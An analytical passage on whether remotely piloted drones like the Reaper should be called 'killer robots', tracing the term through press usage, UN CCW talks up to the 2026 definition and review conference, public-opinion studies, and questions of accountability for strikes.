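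The official term sounds evasive. Killeen and Jordan compare it to "collateral damage", which many people regard as a bland phrase for dead civilians. Journalists have little space for long names and no reason to use abbreviations their readers may not know. Even air force personnel say "drone" in conversation. Killeen and Jordan therefore suggest that the military adopt the word and explain it, using "drone" for an aircraft that people fly remotely and "robot" for a fully autonomous one.

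This would be clearer than arguing with journalists who say "drone", but ordinary English speakers also call remote-controlled machines robots, and they would probably go on calling an autonomous aircraft a drone if it looked like one. The paper offers no evidence that readers infer "killer robot" from "pilotless". Many of the reporters who called the Reaper a robot had described its crew in the same article.

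Killeen and Jordan also object to the broad use of "robot" in *Losing Humanity*. They accept that existing drones have some autonomy, but say that grouping them with machines that cannot feel compassion is misleading. Their most convincing argument is that a Reaper's crew should answer for an attack just as a bomber's crew would, and that people may forget this if they think a robot did it. But their main purpose is to defend remotely piloted aircraft, and Killeen was a serving officer. It suited the RAF for people to group drones with bombers and fighters, and to reserve the frightening word "robot" for machines the RAF did not fly.

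### Is "robot" the wrong word?

In 2013, *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You*, an article in the American magazine Popular Science, attacked killer-robot headlines, though not for calling the Reaper a killer robot. Its main example was a Defense One story headlined "Why America Wants Drones That Can Kill Without Humans", which the sister site Quartz had republished under an even more confident title. The experts in the story mostly argued that such drones were a bad idea. The writer asked who wanted them, since every military and robotics expert the writer had ever interviewed insisted on a human in the loop.

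The writer also admitted contributing to the problem, for instance by including a South Korean sentry gun in a round-up of frightening robots. Others had since used the gun as proof that killer robots existed, although it would fire only if a person ordered it to. The headlines were misleading, but the writer went too far in suggesting that nobody wanted autonomous weapons. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had quoted an American plan for ground vehicles with "an ultimate goal of full autonomy". The article closes with a complaint much like Drone Wars UK's, that real remotely piloted drones were firing missiles at people and journalists had plenty to report about them.

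The word "robot" by itself is not wrong for a Reaper. *Losing Humanity* describes robots as essentially machines that sense and act according to their programming, which a Reaper does when it loses its satellite link. The pilot who told MPs that the aircraft were "not robots" meant that they were not autonomous. Human Rights Watch would have agreed with that and disagreed only about the meaning of "robot".

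"Killer robot" is harder to defend, because a phrase can mean something narrower than its separate words. In 2010 a columnist could call a Predator a killer robot and reasonably claim to mean a robot that kills. By the end of 2013, Human Rights Watch, the campaign and the Red Cross were all using the phrase for weapons that choose their own targets, and readers who had followed the news would probably have understood it that way. The Predator and the Reaper are not killer robots in that sense. Hari was wrong even by the looser standard of 2010, because he had said explicitly that he meant machines that decide to kill.

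## 2014 to 2026: effects on treaty talks and public opinion

Critics say that calling a Reaper a killer robot is inaccurate and does harm by confusing governments that are trying to regulate autonomous weapons, frightening the public and obscuring the role of the people responsible for drone strikes. The claim about governments is the easiest to check, because delegates to the treaty talks make many of their statements in public.

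### What delegates in Geneva disagreed about

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At the second meeting, in April 2015, the American delegate said that the talks were about future weapons and therefore did not cover remotely piloted aircraft, "which as their name implies are not autonomous weapons", or other existing systems (Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). A year later, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016) gave a longer list of such systems, which included remotely piloted aircraft, homing munitions such as torpedoes, and defensive systems such as Patriot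 and Aegis.

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles, and Aegis does much the same from warships. Like the Phalanx gun, both have automatic modes that make them autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition, regardless of their age.

The United States was therefore excluding the Reaper from the talks because people choose its targets, but Patriot and Aegis only because they already existed. The American reading had some basis, since the mandate for the talks referred to "emerging technologies" and campaigners were not mainly worried about missile defence. But the statement combined an accurate point about drones with an exemption for autonomous weapons that American forces already had. The argument from the aircraft's name was also convenient, because air forces had promoted that name themselves.

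Meier complained in 2016 that views of the subject "varied greatly". Some delegates seemed to think that autonomous weapons meant machines that could teach themselves. Others used definitions broad enough to cover simple computer-enabled weapons already in service. The misunderstandings Meier described were not about drones, though a few delegates in the second group may have counted drones as autonomous weapons.

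*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign's record of the 2015 meeting, gives a similar impression. It describes an opening debate in which 32 countries spoke. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan wanted a ban. Eighteen countries were interested in "meaningful human control", a phrase that France found too vague. Wareham coordinated a campaign with "killer robots" in its name, so she had little reason to dwell on any confusion the phrase caused. Meier, whose government flew Reapers, had more reason to dwell on it, but he blamed other things.

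### The definition of September 2026

A group of government experts later spent three years on a text that could become the basis of an agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from that December, covers weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It includes systems whose target parameters a person has set, and systems that only damage objects. The draft makes no exception for existing or defensive weapons, although states kept the option of excluding some types later. This wording covers a Patriot battery that can fire automatically but not the Reaper.

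The group reworded the definition before adopting it on 4 September 2026. That evening the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said delegates had agreed that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of", according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. He said the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's design purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon just by calling it defensive.

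In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that is given only a category of target and finds examples itself, such as a munition that hunts for radars, still meets the definition, but weapons fired at targets that people have already picked apparently do not. In another United Nations transcript from the session, a delegate mentions worries that leaving out "fire-and-forget" systems, which need no guidance after launch, would make the definition too narrow.

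Judging a weapon by its capability rather than by each attack means that a ship's gun with manual and automatic modes counts as autonomous even when a sailor fires it by hand. A Reaper with software that could choose targets and release missiles would also count, even if a pilot still pulled the trigger every time. Outsiders do not have to prove which mode a crew used in a particular strike, but they still have to find out what the software can do, and armed forces rarely publish that.

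Agreement on the wording was limited. Before it was adopted without a vote, Turkey stated for the record that it regarded the definition as descriptive, and that references to human control did not mean constant direct control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Austria regretted that "a few delegations" had forced late changes and deletions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the result good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

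### Why there is still no treaty

That November, a conference of the CCW's members had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to start negotiations.

Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but gave up one part of it after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate"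 instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. States will now elaborate an instrument by consensus, but they have not settled whether it will be legally binding.

Løvold and Lex International, the group that publishes his newsletter, both favour a treaty. But the summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. In September the Russian delegate had said that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. That position does not come from mistaking a Reaper for an autonomous weapon. Loose language may have slowed the talks in their early years, but it does not explain their weak result.

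How states described human control probably mattered more. In 2015, according to Wareham, two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate called for "meaningful" human control or something like it. Meier thought "meaningful" was too subjective and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ten years later, the experts' draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is much closer to the American wording and leaves armed forces more room to decide what is appropriate.

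### What the public thinks, and what newspapers now mean

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had objected to calling drones killer robots, commissioned a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that people were answering without any context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, published in 2016, he reported two survey experiments in which Americans became more supportive if other countries were developing the weapons or if using them would protect American troops.

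Later experiments also found that opinions could change. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans and confirmed a clear aversion to killer robots, but it weakened when the autonomous weapon was less likely to hit the wrong target. This suggests that people who learn how a weapon works can tell remote control from autonomy and have views about the difference.

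The name by itself may matter less than air forces feared. In 2018 Lisa PytlikZillig and colleagues published an experiment, *A Drone by Any Other Name*, that varied the aircraft's name, user and purpose. The purpose, the framing and the trustworthiness of the user all affected support, but the name did not. This casts some doubt on Hammond's view that the word "drone" was a serious source of misunderstanding. But the experiment compared "drone" with other ordinary names for the aircraft, so the result may not apply to a far more loaded phrase like "killer robot".

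Kevin Young and Carpenter came closer to measuring the effect of the films in a 2018 article, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But reminding the average person of such films before asking the question made no difference, so the films may not have caused the opposition. A direct test would be to tell one group that a killer robot carried out a Reaper strike and tell another that a crew carried out the same strike. None of these experiments did that, so the claim that the label turns people against drones remains a guess.

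News coverage of the talks in 2026 mostly used the phrase in the campaign's sense. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) put it in quotation marks and applied it to the weapons under discussion in Geneva. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), in the Spanish newspaper Público, applied it to the same weapons without quotation marks, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA wrote of "AI killer robots". The news agency AFP was more careful, reporting in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the weapons are killer robots "to their critics".

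Reporters covering a UN meeting on autonomous weapons probably pick up the attendees' vocabulary, so these articles are weak evidence about the press in general. Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline about the losses over Iran that year called the aircraft "Reaper drones", whereas the Associated Press had described the same aircraft as an attack robot in 2007.

### Who answers for a strike

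The objection about accountability does not depend on surveys. A reader who is told that a robot did the killing has no obvious reason to ask who supplied the intelligence, who approved the attack, or which government decided that people in that place were legitimate targets. The experts' draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", even for weapons that really are autonomous. Transferring it to a Reaper is even harder to justify, because a person pilots the aircraft.

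The label "killer robot" can hide the human decisions behind a drone strike, as one in Kabul shows. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper fired a Hellfire at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Americans had watched the car for about eight hours and mistaken its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State bomber. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. The inspector general left any discipline to commanders, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

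But the official name did not produce accountability either. "Remotely piloted aircraft" draws attention to the pilot, who neither wrote the rules for the strike nor gathered most of the intelligence. Whether "killer robots" hides responsibility depends a good deal on what else the writer says. The columnist who used the phrase for the CIA's drones in 2010 was arguing that the CIA's own staff were unlawful combatants. Hari's column hides responsibility much more, because it describes machines that decide for themselves.

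Some critics of drone strikes worry that talk of killer robots distracts the public from the drones already killing people. The 2015 meeting in Geneva partly supports this complaint. Delegates from 90 countries, along with 50 campaigners, spent a week discussing fully autonomous weapons, which no state there said it was actively pursuing. The agenda did not include the victims of armed Predators, which had by then been in use for more than thirteen years.

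This does not show that the campaign took attention away from those victims. Drone Wars UK worked on both subjects, and a conference about types of weapon was never a promising place to challenge a government's policy on targeted killing. Nobody appears to have measured whether coverage of drone deaths fell as coverage of autonomous weapons grew. If the complaint is right, though, it counts more against reserving "killer robot" for autonomous weapons than against applying it to Predators, since the looser use at least keeps Predators in the coverage.

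### When a person only approves

The distinction between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous weapon is clearest when people find the target, as Reaper crews and their intelligence staff traditionally have. It is less useful when software proposes the target and a person merely approves it.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and officers described checking little more than whether the person was a man. The army denied using a system that identifies terrorists and said its software only helped analysts cross-check information. If the officers were right, a human was involved in each of these attacks but decided very little.

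People were giving nominal approval to weapon systems' decisions before the current wave of AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both men on board. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because the system had wrongly classified the jet as a missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the American army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

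Systems like these, which need a person's approval, still fall outside the campaign's and the Red Cross's definitions. These exclusions keep the proposed ban narrow enough to negotiate. They would also let a government comply with the ban by having a person give final approval, however little that person knows.

The campaign seems to have difficulty keeping to its own definition. According to Løvold, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned after the November conference that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was already in use. AI in the targeting cycle includes software that only proposes targets, which the campaign's definition leaves out. The experts' draft more modestly asks states to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, but only in weapons that meet the draft's definition.

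Outsiders can rarely check how much control a person had over a strike. A video of an explosion does not show whether someone studied the target for eight hours or for 20 seconds, or whether anyone approved the attack. Investigators would need the system's logs, which belong to the armed force that carried out the strike. There is at least a long public record of Reaper crews describing their decisions to attack. For newer weapons, the public often has to trust the claim that "a human was in the loop".
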